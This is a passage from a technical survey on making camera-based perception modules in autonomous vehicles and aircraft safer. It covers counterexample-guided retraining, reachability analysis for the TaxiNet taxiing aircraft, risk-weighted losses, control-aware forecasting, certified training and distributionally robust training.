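- *Human-Interpretable Uncertainty Explanations for Point Cloud Registration* (2025) used BALD, together with a step that keeps the selected examples varied, for a robot that aligns three-dimensional scans. Accuracy reached 95.6% to 100% on three datasets. But the labels described why an alignment was uncertain, so the result does not show that the alignments themselves improved.

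The selected frames can also be redundant. If a test car follows an unusual trailer for a minute, the ensemble may disagree about hundreds of nearly identical frames, although labeling a few of them would be enough. *ActiveAugment* (2026) therefore recommends choosing batches that are diverse as well as uncertain. Some methods score the whole batch together, so a second, nearly identical frame adds little to the total.

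*Diffusion-Driven Two-Stage Active Learning for Low-Budget Semantic Segmentation* (2025) collects a diverse pool of candidates, then selects the most informative pixels from it. It also warns against relying on disagreement alone, because a confident model and an unconfident one can have the same disagreement score for a pixel.

Even a diverse selection can include only situations that someone has recorded, and it will miss mistakes that all the models share. Because the models usually learn from the same data, they are likely to share mistakes in situations that the data leave out.

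### Searching for the module's mistakes

A simulator can produce situations that nobody has recorded. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, used one to find a module's mistakes and retrain on them:

1. Choose a scene and render it as an image.
2. Run the module on the image and compare its output with ground truth, which the program knows because it placed the objects itself.
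3. If the module gets the image wrong, save the image with its correct label.
4. After collecting enough images, add them to the training data, retrain the module and search again.

Dreossi and colleagues called the saved images counterexamples. In safety work, the term usually refers only to situations in which the closed loop violates its safety specification. An image that the module gets wrong may not lead to a violation.

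Their program generated images of one to three cars on a road, using 36 car models and 35 backgrounds, and varied the cars' positions and the image's brightness, sharpness, contrast and color. The module was squeezeDet, a network that detects objects for autonomous driving. After training on 1,500 random images, its precision and recall were about 98% on 750 others. The search still found many images on which the module's precision or recall was below 75%.

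They then retrained the detector with 750 of these images and tested it on other images that the original detector had gotten wrong. For comparison, they trained a detector on ordinary augmented data, meaning cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original images.

| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Original images and altered copies | 0.70 | 0.81 |
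| Original images and mistakes from a random search | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Original images and mistakes from an evenly spread search | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The evenly spread search covers the possible scenes with fewer gaps than the random search. It gave slightly better precision but took 92 seconds to find each mistake, compared with 30 seconds for the random search.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing images the original detector got wrong, because those images also add new scenes, while the altered copies don't. A fairer comparison would have been with a detector trained on 750 new images chosen at random.

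Dreossi and colleagues also recorded the details of each mistake in an error table. The most common car models in one table were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, all of which have unusual designs. When they focused the search on patterns from the table, 10,000 attempts produced 329 mistakes, compared with 103 for the random search. Retraining on 250 of the new images worked about as well as retraining on 750 images from the random search.

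*VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analyzing AI-based systems, later included both the retraining loop and the error tables.

### Finding states that lead to failure

Searching for the module's mistakes doesn't account for how the controller will respond to them. Dreossi and colleagues left retraining on failures of the whole system to future work. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) retrained on such failures for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway.

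The aircraft is a Cessna 208B moving at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. A neural network called TaxiNet uses the camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A simple controller then steers toward the centerline. On the main runway in the study, the system fails if the aircraft gets 10 m or more from the centerline.

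Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to find every starting state from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds, a set called a backward reachable tube. Finding it by simulating ten seconds of taxiing from each state would be slow because every simulation requires many camera images. They estimated that a million simulations at six seconds of computing time each would take about 70 days.

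Working backward in time is much faster. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the edge of the runway, with a negative value if the aircraft has already left. Let V(x, t) be the smallest value of l that the aircraft will reach between time t and the end of the ten seconds. At the end, V equals l. For a short time step Δ before that,

V(x, t) = min{l(x), V(x′, t + Δ)},

where x′ is the state that the aircraft reaches from x in one step. The aircraft will leave the runway if V is negative, and a value of zero means that it reaches the edge. The tube therefore contains every state where V(x, 0) ≤ 0.

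The program needs only one image to find x′. The image determines TaxiNet's estimate and therefore the steering command. The program doesn't have to simulate the rest of the journey because V(x′, t + Δ) already accounts for it. It can also reuse the image at every time step, since TaxiNet always gives the same estimate for the same image.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, did this calculation earlier on a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states. They also calculated the tube for an aircraft with perfect perception, which is a useful comparison because retraining cannot help in states where even perfect perception would fail. The additional failures with TaxiNet were mostly near the edges of the runway. When the aircraft is near an edge and facing away from the center, the camera captures little of the runway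 and TaxiNet makes large errors. LaneNet, the lane-detection network, had trouble in similar positions.

The 2024 study added three times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. Each added variable makes a grid much larger, so Chakraborty and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate V from about a million sampled states. The whole process took about 15 hours, less than a hundredth of the estimated time for the simulations. Most of the 15 hours went into rendering images and running TaxiNet on them. The approximation could miss a small group of unsafe states.

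The tubes revealed some failures that would have been hard to guess. In one morning case, TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centerline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same position. From another position, the aircraft taxied safely in the morning but left the runway at night because the centerline was not clearly visible. Cloud cover made little difference.

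### Why errors and uncertainty are poor substitutes

Calculating a tube requires a simulator and a model of the aircraft's motion. Chakraborty and colleagues tested three easier methods, such as labeling an image as a failure whenever TaxiNet made a large error or was uncertain, and found that none of the three produced labels that matched the tube's.

Prediction error didn't reliably identify the states that led to failure. Sometimes TaxiNet made a large error but the controller recovered and kept the aircraft on the runway, and from other states a small error grew into a failure. Changing the threshold for a "large" error didn't solve the problem.

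The ensemble consisted of five versions of TaxiNet trained from different random starting points, and variance above a threshold in their estimates counted as a failure. In one group of unsafe states, all five versions made similar mistakes, so the variance was low. Near the middle of the range of states, their estimates disagreed even though the aircraft was safe.

The third score came from SCOD (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection), which examines how small changes to a network's weights would affect its output for an image. The image gets a high score if these effects differ greatly from those for the training images, which suggests that training did little to determine the network's output for that image. SCOD did better than the other two scores but still missed many failures, particularly in the left half of the map of states.

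The study compares these scores on maps of the aircraft's states and gives no overall error rate, so it doesn't show how much worse each score would be in practice. It also tests them only as failure labels, which is how they would be used to train a runtime failure detector. The study didn't retrain TaxiNet on images chosen by ensemble disagreement. Doing so might still have improved its estimates, but the maps suggest that disagreement would have selected safe states for labeling and missed some dangerous ones.

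### Retraining on the failures

To retrain TaxiNet, Chakraborty and colleagues collected images from the unsafe states on one runway in clear weather, in the morning and at night. The simulator supplied the correct position and heading for each image. They added the images to the original training data, repeating them to give them enough influence, and continued training the existing network with the same settings.

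Retraining the network reduced the volume of the tube by 20%. Its predictions also improved beyond the runway that supplied the failures. On a test runway in Atlanta that had contributed no images to the new data, average prediction error fell by 10% over 125 random journeys.

It is less clear how much safer the aircraft became. A 20% smaller tube doesn't mean 20% fewer failures, because an aircraft doesn't start from every state equally often. The remaining tube also includes states so close to the edge that the aircraft would fail even with perfect perception. Excluding these states would give a better measure of what retraining achieved. Training without them could also be more effective, although their images may still improve the network's estimates in other states.

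As with the car detector, this experiment lacks a comparison with new random images. TaxiNet might have improved simply because it received more images of the runway at night. To measure how much finding failures helped, researchers would need to retrain a second copy on the same number of randomly chosen images and calculate its tube too.

### New failures and lost abilities

Retraining changes the whole network, so fixing one failure can cause another. On the Atlanta runway, the retrained TaxiNet fixed some of the original's failures but introduced new ones in states where the original had kept the aircraft safe. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the new failures to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns from new data.

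Dreossi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. They ran three cycles of searching and retraining, each time continuing with the best detector. The third detector's precision on ordinary images was 99.7%, up from 98.5% for the original. But on the mistakes from the first cycle, its precision was 84%, slightly below the second detector's 86%. Engineers who tested only on ordinary images would not have noticed this decline.

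The usual way to limit forgetting is to mix old and new data, as both studies did, but the right mixture varies. Dreossi and colleagues tried adding mistakes equal to 8%, 17%, 35% and 50% of the original training set. The 17% mixture produced the best detector in the first and third cycles, and the 50% mixture did in the second. They also kept half of the mistakes from each cycle for testing, which let them check whether an old problem had returned.

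Mixing data doesn't prevent new failures, so engineers also have to search for them after retraining. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend repeating the search but ran only one cycle. Dreossi and colleagues' first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They describe the growing difficulty as an informal sign of increasing assurance.

A long search without a failure is stronger evidence if it samples situations as often as they occur in operation. After 1,000 such tests with no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A search guided by an error table can't give this estimate, because it deliberately tests some situations more often than they occur in operation. It is a good way to find training data, but engineers need a separate test to estimate the failure rate.

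Neither kind of search can find a failure outside the situations it covers. Dreossi and colleagues' program had 35 backgrounds, so it could not reveal a problem with a kind of road that none of them showed. With the retrained TaxiNet, the aircraft still left the Atlanta runway where another runway joined from the right, a feature missing from the new training data. Engineers would have had to add a runway with a junction, because repeating the search on the first runway would not have helped.

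Adding more data of the same kind can also stop helping long before a system is safe. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026) trained robot policies on demonstrations of household tasks, such as moving objects without spilling or tipping anything, using only demonstrations that completed the task and passed an automatic check of the safety specification. Training raised the share of attempts that were safe and successful from almost zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the policy. But among attempts in which the robot engaged with a task object, 21% to 42% still violated the specification, and adding more of the same demonstrations did not eliminate these violations.

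These policies control the whole robot, so the result doesn't apply directly to a perception module. But it does suggest a reason to retrain on a system's own failures. Flawless demonstrations may contain few examples of the situations a robot gets into after making a mistake.

### Repair that has to pass verification

Developers can also use counterexamples to change the controller. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021) searched a simulator for violations of the safety specification and used them to build a simple model of the perception module's errors. They then designed a controller to tolerate those errors, and repeated the process until the search found no more violations. In their experience, this improved safety with far less data than retraining the module. The approach is similar to making the car brake at 48 m instead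 of improving its distance estimates, and it can also make the car unnecessarily cautious.

A search that finds no more violations doesn't prove that none exist. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that accepts a repaired controller only if it passes formal verification in the closed loop. ReachECO applies to controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take one action in each cell.

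The method starts with all the allowed initial states and calculates, for each later step, a set that contains every state the system could reach. If the system could become unsafe, the method looks for a different action. Sometimes no action helps because the mistake happened earlier, as when a car is already going too fast to stop. The method then goes back one step at a time until it finds an action that helps.

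Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for a single controller that satisfies every repair while staying close to the original. Verification then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect. The method either returns a controller proved safe for a stated period or indefinitely, or reports that it could not find one.

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on cruise control, where a car must not hit a slower car ahead. They gave it the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. It repaired and verified all five controllers in about two seconds each, changing about 8% of each controller on average. Alternating between verification and ordinary retraining also produced safe controllers of the same type, but changed about 97%. Retraining can therefore end in a proof of safety if a verifier checks the result, but local repairs preserve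 most of the controller's behavior.

A proof can be worth the effort even when random tests find no failures. In another of their tests, a controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 random test drives, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO fixed it by changing 39 cells. The violation may have been too rare for the random tests to find, or it may not have been real, because the verifier overestimates the set of states the car can reach.

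This method does not transfer directly to a perception module. The verifier requires the action the system will take in every state, but with a camera the action depends on the image. This raises the same obstacle as proving that a module conforms to a perception contract. ReachECO can make a local repair by changing the action in one cell because the controller receives the state. A perception module would first have to identify the cell from the image, and it may be getting that step wrong. Kresse and colleagues also tested only systems with a few state variables.

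Engineers could still provide part of the missing link by proving a contract correct and then retraining the module until it conforms to the contract on labeled images, although they would still rely on tests to check conformance.

Two parts of the approach are useful even without a proof. First, the data to change may come from several steps before the failure. If an aircraft leaves the runway, the most useful image to label may be the first that caused it to turn the wrong way, not the last one before the edge. Second, engineers should judge a retrained module by running the whole system again, including in situations where the old module was safe. For TaxiNet, this means recalculating the tube and looking for states that have become unsafe, even if its total volume has gone down.

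## How can training make the remaining errors less dangerous?

Retraining on failures reduces a module's errors but doesn't eliminate them, because images contain noise and both training data and network capacity are limited. But engineers can influence which errors remain. Ordinary training penalizes an error according to its size. Corso and colleagues also took the consequences of each error into account, an approach they call risk-driven design. Their aircraft detector avoided more collisions at almost the same accuracy.

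### Estimating the consequences of an error

To find out how dangerous each error would be, Corso and colleagues replaced the neural network with a source of random errors. They then described the closed loop as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions with states, actions, a cost, and the probability of each next state after an action. The controller, which usually chooses the actions, is fixed here, and the "action" in state s is the perception error ε. The controller receives s + ε and responds with g(s + ε), so the next state s′ has probability T(s′ | s, g(s + ε)).

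The calculation also needs a rough model of how often each error occurs. Engineers can base it on an existing module or on their own judgment. For the pendulum, Corso and colleagues assumed Gaussian errors with a mean of zero. The cost was the pendulum's angle from the vertical at the end of a 20-step episode.

An error in the first step can lead to many different costs, because the later errors are random. The average cost may hide a small chance of disaster, so Corso and colleagues used conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that is also common in finance. For a random cost Z and a number α between 0 and 1,

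VaR_α(Z) = min{z | P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α},

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ VaR_α(Z)].

If α is 0.9, the value at risk is the level that the cost Z has a 90% chance of not exceeding, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst 10% of cases. CVaR equals the ordinary average when α = 0 and approaches the worst possible cost as α approaches 1.

Suppose that after error A the pendulum's final angle is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 20 degrees, and after error B anywhere between 0 and 28 degrees. B is slightly better on average, with a mean of 14 degrees compared with 15 for A. But with α = 0.9 the CVaR is 19.5 degrees for A and 26.6 for B, so A is safer by this measure.

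The risk of making error ε in state s is the CVaR of the future cost:

ρ(s, ε) = CVaR_α[Z(s, ε)].

A high α is a precaution against a poor error model. Engineers calculate the risk before the module exists, so its errors may be worse than they assumed.

The program calculates ρ backward from the end of the episode, much like the calculation of the unsafe states for the taxiing aircraft, but it stores a distribution of costs for each state and error instead of a single value. The pendulum calculation used 41 angles, 41 angular velocities and 50 levels of cost, and took less than a minute on one processor. Corso and colleagues left problems with more state variables to future work.

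### Adding risk to the training loss

The new loss is the ordinary one plus a penalty for risk:

L_R(s, ŝ) = L(s, ŝ) + λρ(s, ŝ − s),

where λ sets the importance of the penalty. L pushes every error toward zero, while ρ pushes errors in whichever direction is safer. For the leaning pendulum, the penalty pushes the estimate upward, because overestimating the lean is safer.

A short calculation shows by how much. Suppose L is the squared error and the risk changes at a constant rate k near zero error. The loss is then ε² + λkε plus a constant, and it is smallest when

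ε = −λk/2.

If overestimating reduces the risk, k is negative and the best error is positive. Training then gives the module a deliberate bias, like the one that made the braking car stop early, except that this bias can change with the state. If every error is equally risky, k is zero and the module learns to predict the true value.

If an image is consistent with several angles, training can teach the module to choose a safer estimate for that image without changing its estimates for clearer ones. Engineers could in principle program some of this bias into the controller instead, but the controller receives only the estimate, not the image.

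Training also requires the loss to have a gradient, which shows how a small change in the network would affect the loss. The pendulum's risks were stored in a table, so Corso and colleagues trained a separate small network to approximate them smoothly.

The aircraft detector needed a different solution because it gives a yes-or-no answer. Let ε be 0 if it detects the other aircraft and 1 if it misses it. The answer changes abruptly when the detector's confidence p̂ crosses a threshold, so its gradient is useless for training. The penalty therefore uses the confidence directly:

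ρ(s, p̂) = p̂ρ(s, 0) + (1 − p̂)ρ(s, 1).

Raising p̂ by 0.1 reduces this penalty by a tenth of the difference between the risk of a miss and the risk of a detection. Greater confidence therefore reduces the penalty most where a detection would reduce risk the most. The risk term does not penalize false alarms, because in this system they affect efficiency but not the risk of collision. The ordinary loss still discourages them.

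### Choosing states where accuracy matters

The same risks can guide the choice of training data. Corso and colleagues gave each state the weight

w(s) = max ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0),

where the maximum is over all the errors that they considered. The weight is the difference between the risk of the worst error and the risk of no error. The table shows made-up risks, in degrees, for a pendulum that fails at 45 degrees.

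| State | Risk with no error | Risk with the worst error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling too fast to recover | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Leaning but recoverable | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| Nearly upright | 3 | 15 | 12 |

The first state is the most dangerous, but its weight is zero because the motor is too weak to save the pendulum even with a perfect estimate. The method differs from the taxiing experiment, which collected images of every state that leads to failure, including those where even perfect perception would fail.

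To build the training set, the program proposes states at random and keeps each one with a probability proportional to its weight. In this example it could keep every leaning state, 30% of the nearly upright ones and none of the hopeless ones.

However, the weight does not account for how likely the worst error is or how often the system reaches the state. A rare state could take up much of the training set because of an error that the module hardly ever makes. Engineers with good estimates of these frequencies could include them in the weight.

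### Results for the pendulum and the aircraft

Corso and colleagues tested the two techniques separately on the pendulum, with runs of up to 500 steps and five trials for each setting. To test the loss, they trained modules on 10,000 examples with added image noise. The mean time to failure rose from 234 steps with the ordinary loss to 492 with the new one. To test the choice of data, they allowed only 50 training examples. The mean time to failure rose from 152 steps when they chose the examples uniformly to the full 500 in every trial when they chose them by risk.

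These are the best results from five values of α for each technique. The other four values gave means of 391 to 489 steps with the new loss and 273 to 438 with the new data. All beat the corresponding baseline, but the weakest result with the new data, 273 steps with a standard error of 65, is hard to distinguish from its baseline of 152 with a standard error of 89.

Performance fell when α was too high. Corso and colleagues suggest that this is because constant pessimism makes failure look inevitable in every state, which removes the training incentive for accuracy in any of them. Engineers therefore can't assume that the most cautious setting is the safest.

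In the aircraft test, the controller could command the aircraft to climb, descend or do nothing. Without any action, all 1,000 encounters would have ended in a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally of each other. Corso and colleagues trained three networks with each method.

| Training method | Change in near mid-air collisions | Precision | Recall |
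|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Baseline | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk in the loss | Slight decrease | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Data chosen by risk | −33% | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | −37% | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Most of the improvement came from the data. The highest weights went to states in which the aircraft had just enough time to avoid a collision if the detector found the other aircraft. When a collision was only moments away, the weight was low because detection came too late to help.

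But the comparison may overstate the value of choosing data by risk. The ordinary training images showed the other aircraft at random positions and orientations. Corso and colleagues created the risk-weighted images using speeds of 45 to 55 m/s and relative headings of 120 to 240 degrees, the same ranges they used to generate the test encounters. Some of the 33% may therefore come from training on views that resembled the test. To measure the effect of the weights alone, they would also need a set of images chosen from the same ranges without regard to risk.

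The method also assumes that the module's error depends only on the current state, so it doesn't apply to modules that combine estimates over time. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee safety either.

### Forecasts that change what the car does

A forecaster's errors also differ in importance. Ordinary training gives equal weight to a pedestrian ahead of the car and one behind it, although the first is much more likely to affect its driving. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, weighted each pedestrian by the effect that a different forecast would have on the controller:

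1. Give the controller the paths that everyone actually took in a recorded scene, and note its output.
2. Replace one pedestrian's path with a path sampled from the forecaster, and run the controller again.
3. Repeat this for several samples, and use the largest change in the controller's output as the pedestrian's weight, w_n.
4. Train the forecaster to maximize Σ w_n log q(y_n | x), where q(y_n | x) is the probability it gives to the pedestrian's actual path y_n after observing the scene x.

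This only requires running the controller, so engineers don't need its gradient. A second version doesn't need the controller during training. It trains a network to imitate the car's driving and uses the network's attention to each pedestrian as the weight.

McAllister and colleagues tested the forecasters in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car drove along a 200 m stretch of road while pedestrians walked beside the road and sometimes crossed it. They crossed more often in the test than in the training data. The table gives the results of 100 drives with each forecaster. Displacement error is the average distance between the forecast and actual paths.

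| Forecaster | Collisions | Average speed | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11 | 10.0 m/s | 2.09 m |
| Weighted by largest control change | 1 | 9.5 m/s | 2.14 m |
| Weighted by average control change | 7 | 8.9 m/s | 2.29 m |
| Weighted by the controller's gradient | 4 | 9.5 m/s | 1.98 m |
| Trained only on the change in control | 14 | 10.5 m/s | 3.48 m |
| Simulator's true pedestrian model | 2 | 10.5 m/s | 1.58 m |

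The fall from 11 collisions to one is unlikely to be chance, but 100 drives are too few to distinguish one collision from two or four. The best forecaster's displacement error was only 2% higher than with ordinary training. The car also drove about 5% slower, so greater caution may explain some of the drop in collisions. Attention weights helped less. The same network had 11 collisions without them and nine with them.

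Ignoring ordinary accuracy altogether did not work. The forecaster trained only on the change in control had the largest displacement error in the table and caused the most collisions.

Unlike the risk ρ, these weights don't distinguish between dangerous and harmless changes in control. A forecast that makes the car brake unnecessarily can count as much as one that stops it from braking. Changing one path at a time can also give the wrong weight. Suppose two pedestrians cross side by side. If the forecaster misses either one, the car still brakes for the other, so both weights are zero and training does nothing to prevent the forecaster from missing both.

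### What later work has found

*FocalAD*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses a similar idea in a model that handles perception, forecasting and planning. It scores each nearby road user's influence on the car's plan, selects the top five, and gives their forecasts extra weight in the loss. Adding this loss cut the collision rate from 0.12% to 0.09% on the nuScenes recordings, and from 1.11% to 0.97% on a harder set with sudden cut-ins and other aggressive driving. The complete model's forecasts were no less accurate overall than those of SparseDrive, the model it builds on, with a displacement error of 0.61 m compared with 0.62 m. In closed-loop simulation, though, it completed only about one more of the 220 routes than SparseDrive (17.3% compared with 16.7%).

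*STRAP* (2025) multiplies the forecasting loss by a factor that grows exponentially with the danger of the situation. This is simpler than using the weight w(s) because it doesn't involve the controller, but it also gives a large weight to dangerous situations where a better forecast wouldn't help, which w(s) was designed to avoid.

The cost in ordinary accuracy depends on the model as well as the loss. Liao and colleagues, who retrained SparseDrive to locate the near side of objects more accurately, weight each point of an object by

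(distance to the object's center / distance to the point)^a.

For an object whose near side, center and far side are 8, 10 and 12 m away, a = 4 gives the near side about five times the weight of the far side. With a = 2, SparseDrive lost less accuracy than with a = 4 but also avoided fewer collisions. The figures are averages over ten training runs:

| Weighting | Standard detection score | Collision rate |
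|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 0.111% |
| a = 2 | 51.7% | 0.086% |
| a = 4 | 51.5% | 0.078% |

But two detectors became slightly more accurate when trained with the same loss. With a = 4, mean average precision rose from 46.9% to 47.6% for one, and the standard detection score rose from 52.1% to 52.5% for the other. The comparison models received the same amount of extra training, so training time doesn't explain the gains.

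Other researchers train modules on the consequences of their outputs. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the detector's output as an action and rewards the detector for accurate detection and safe behavior in a simulator. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) trains forecasters in a closed loop, so that their training includes the situations that follow from their own predictions. The goal is to make the forecaster more robust instead of relying on large safety buffers in the planner, which make driving less efficient.

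This work is closely related to decision-focused learning, which trains a predictor to produce good decisions. In the notation of *3D-Learning* (2026), training minimizes f(y*(ĉ), c), where y*(ĉ) is the decision that seems best under the predicted conditions ĉ, and f is the loss from that decision under the true conditions c. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary accuracy can be misleading because a small error near a decision boundary may change the decision.

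Decision boundaries also make training difficult because most small changes to the predictor leave the decision unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) avoids gradients by trying several changes to the predictor's parameters and moving toward those that lead to better decisions. The paper reports strong results on standard optimization problems. Using the method for a driving system could take a lot of computation, because engineers might have to run the closed loop many times to evaluate each change.

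All these methods assume that the controller makes good use of the module's output. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) tested this on planners that combine forecasting and planning by giving them the paths that other road users actually took. The planners did not drive better overall. In one example, a planner hit a pedestrian when given the correct forecast but avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate one.

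Before retraining a forecaster, engineers can test whether perfect forecasts make the system safer. If they don't, better training probably won't either, and weights calculated from the controller's responses may reflect the controller's flaws. Distelzweig and colleagues improved driving by giving the planner better candidate routes and using forecasts mainly to check for collisions.

### Training against worst-case inputs

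The methods so far deal with errors on images like those in the training data. Adversarial training also prepares the module for altered images. It looks for the small change d to each image o that causes the largest loss, then trains the module to do well on the altered image:

min over f of the average of [max L(f(o + d), s) over all |d| ≤ r],

where r is the largest change allowed to any pixel. This is a min-max objective. The inner search usually takes a few steps in the direction that increases the loss, so it can miss the worst change. A module may do well on every altered image that the search finds and still fail on another.

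Interval bounds cover every allowed change to an image because the program passes a range of brightness for each pixel through the network. Suppose a tiny network estimates, in meters, how far a car is from the center of its lane. Its two input pixels have brightness a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and each can change by up to 0.1. One neuron computes a + b, another computes a − b, and the network subtracts the second result from the first to get its estimate.

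The first neuron's output is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second's is between 0 and 0.4, so the estimate is between 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 m and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2 m. This range is certified, meaning that no allowed change can push the estimate outside it. But it is twice as wide as necessary, because the estimate equals (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is between 0.6 and 1.0 m. The calculation loses precision because it treats the two neurons as independent, although they depend on the same pixels.

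In certified training, engineers calculate the loss from the worst estimate in the range, so training both moves the estimate toward the truth and narrows the range.

Both kinds of training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a module can estimate a distance from either of two cues. A faint texture changes in brightness by exactly 0.001 per meter, so it gives the exact distance on unaltered images. A strong shadow changes by 0.02 per meter but has random noise of 0.02, which causes a typical error of 1 m. If the brightness of each cue can be altered by 0.03, the alteration can add 30 m of error to the texture-based estimate but only 1.5 m to the shadow-based one. Worst-case training therefore teaches the module to rely on the shadow, which raises the typical error on unaltered images from zero to 1 m. How much accuracy a real module loses depends on how much it relied on faint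 cues and on how large r is.

### From a certified range to a safe controller

A certified range is useful to a controller because it bounds the module's error. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) calculate the range of estimates that the network could produce and use it to find the largest possible error, η. They then calculate every state that the system could reach with errors up to η. If all of these states are safe, the system is safe over the period that the calculation covers.

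Suppose that the car in the lane must stay within 1 m of the center. At each step the controller moves the car back by half of its estimated offset, and wind can push it by up to 0.35 m. If the true offset is x, the error is e and the wind moves the car by v, the next offset is

x − 0.5(x + e) + v = 0.5x − 0.5e + v.

A car that starts within 1 m of the center can end up at most 0.5 + 0.5η + 0.35 m from it. If η is 0.3 m or less, this distance is no more than 1 m, so a car that starts in the safe area would always stay there.

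If the true offset in the network example is 0.8 m, the exact range of 0.6 to 1.0 m gives an error of at most 0.2 m, which is small enough. The imprecise interval bound of 0.4 to 1.2 m allows an error of up to 0.4 m, which is too large, so the proof would fail even though the network's actual errors are acceptable.

Wang and colleagues use a more precise method that considers the cases where a neuron is active and inactive separately. Each neuron handled this way doubles the number of combinations, so they do this only for the most important neurons and look back only a few layers at a time.

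The proof also needs a bound for every image the car could encounter. Wang and colleagues note that proving such a global bound is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in all cases, and that existing methods worked only for small, simple networks. Their method checks safety for a limited period around the current observation. They describe the problem of designing a perception module that keeps the system safe for all allowed inputs but do not solve it.

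Their method also assumes that the module is perfectly accurate when nobody has altered the image. If the lane module had an error of 0.15 m on an unaltered image and the alteration could add another 0.2 m, the total could reach 0.35 m and the proof would fail. Wang and colleagues say their method could include the error on unaltered images if engineers had a bound for it, but that finding one is generally very hard.

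### Fog, new runways and faulty cameras

A bound on pixel changes says little about many of the problems that a camera meets outdoors. In a simple model of fog, a pixel of brightness J becomes

tJ + (1 − t)A,

where A is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of light that gets through. With A = 0.8 and t = 0.5, a dark car changes from 0.1 to 0.45 and the road behind it from 0.5 to 0.65. The car's brightness has changed by 0.35. Research on image classifiers often uses a limit of 8 out of 255 gray levels, which is about 0.03.

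Raising the limit to 0.35 would not solve the problem, because it would also allow an image in which the car and the road both have a brightness of 0.3. The car would be invisible in that image, and no training could teach a network to find it. A better approach is to let t vary between 0.5 and 1 and train or certify the module for that set of images. This covers fog much more efficiently, but only fog that follows the formula.

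A new runway is harder to describe in this way. The network that mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centerline had a clear view. A certificate for small changes to images of other runways would not cover this runway, because its images differ from those by far more than small changes in brightness.

A bound on pixel changes can also fail to cover sensor faults. A frozen camera keeps sending the same ordinary image, with no altered pixels. The module may correctly estimate where the aircraft was ten seconds ago while the aircraft moves toward the edge of the runway. To cover this fault, engineers would need to simulate frozen images during training and give the module information that reveals them, such as the time each image was taken or data from another sensor.

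### Training for the worst conditions in the data

If engineers have images of fog or night driving, they can train for these conditions without describing them mathematically. Distributionally robust training prepares a module for data that contain a different mix of situations. One version divides the data into groups and minimizes the average loss in the worst group:

min over f of max over g of E_g[L].

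Suppose 90% of the data come from clear days, 9% from nights and 1% from fog, and engineers can choose between two modules.

| Module | Error on clear days | Error at night | Error in fog | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 10.0 m | 1.18 m |
| B | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 4.0 m | 1.62 m |

Ordinary training favors A because its average error is lower. Training for the worst group favors B, which is much better in fog but has a 37% higher average error. Which is safer depends on the controller. If the controller prevents the car from driving in fog, A is the better choice.

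The largest error may also come from noise that training can't remove. If no module could do better than 4 m in fog, training with this objective wouldn't target the error at night unless it exceeded 4 m. Engineers can reduce this problem by measuring how far each group's error is above the best achievable level, but they would need to estimate that level. Groups with only a few images are also a problem, because the module may memorize them.

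A second version doesn't need groups. It minimizes the worst average loss over all distributions Q that are close enough to the distribution P of the training data:

min over f of max E_Q[L] over all Q near P.

The definition of "near" determines which distributions the module is trained to handle. If Q can give each example up to ten times its usual weight, the worst Q puts all the weight on the 10% of examples with the highest loss. The expected loss under that Q is the CVaR of the loss with α = 0.9. Corso and colleagues applied the same measure to the future cost of an error, while here it applies to errors across the training data. Engineers could combine the two by using a loss that includes the cost of the resulting action. 3D-Learning develops a distributionally robust form of decision-focused learning, though for computing and communication networks.

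Reweighting can give rare examples more weight but can't create missing ones. If the training data contain no runway junctions, multiplying their weight by ten still gives zero. Other versions let Q include altered examples, but if they measure closeness by the change in each pixel, they have the same problems as adversarial training with fog and new runways.

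## Can an uncertainty estimate be trained for the decision that uses it?

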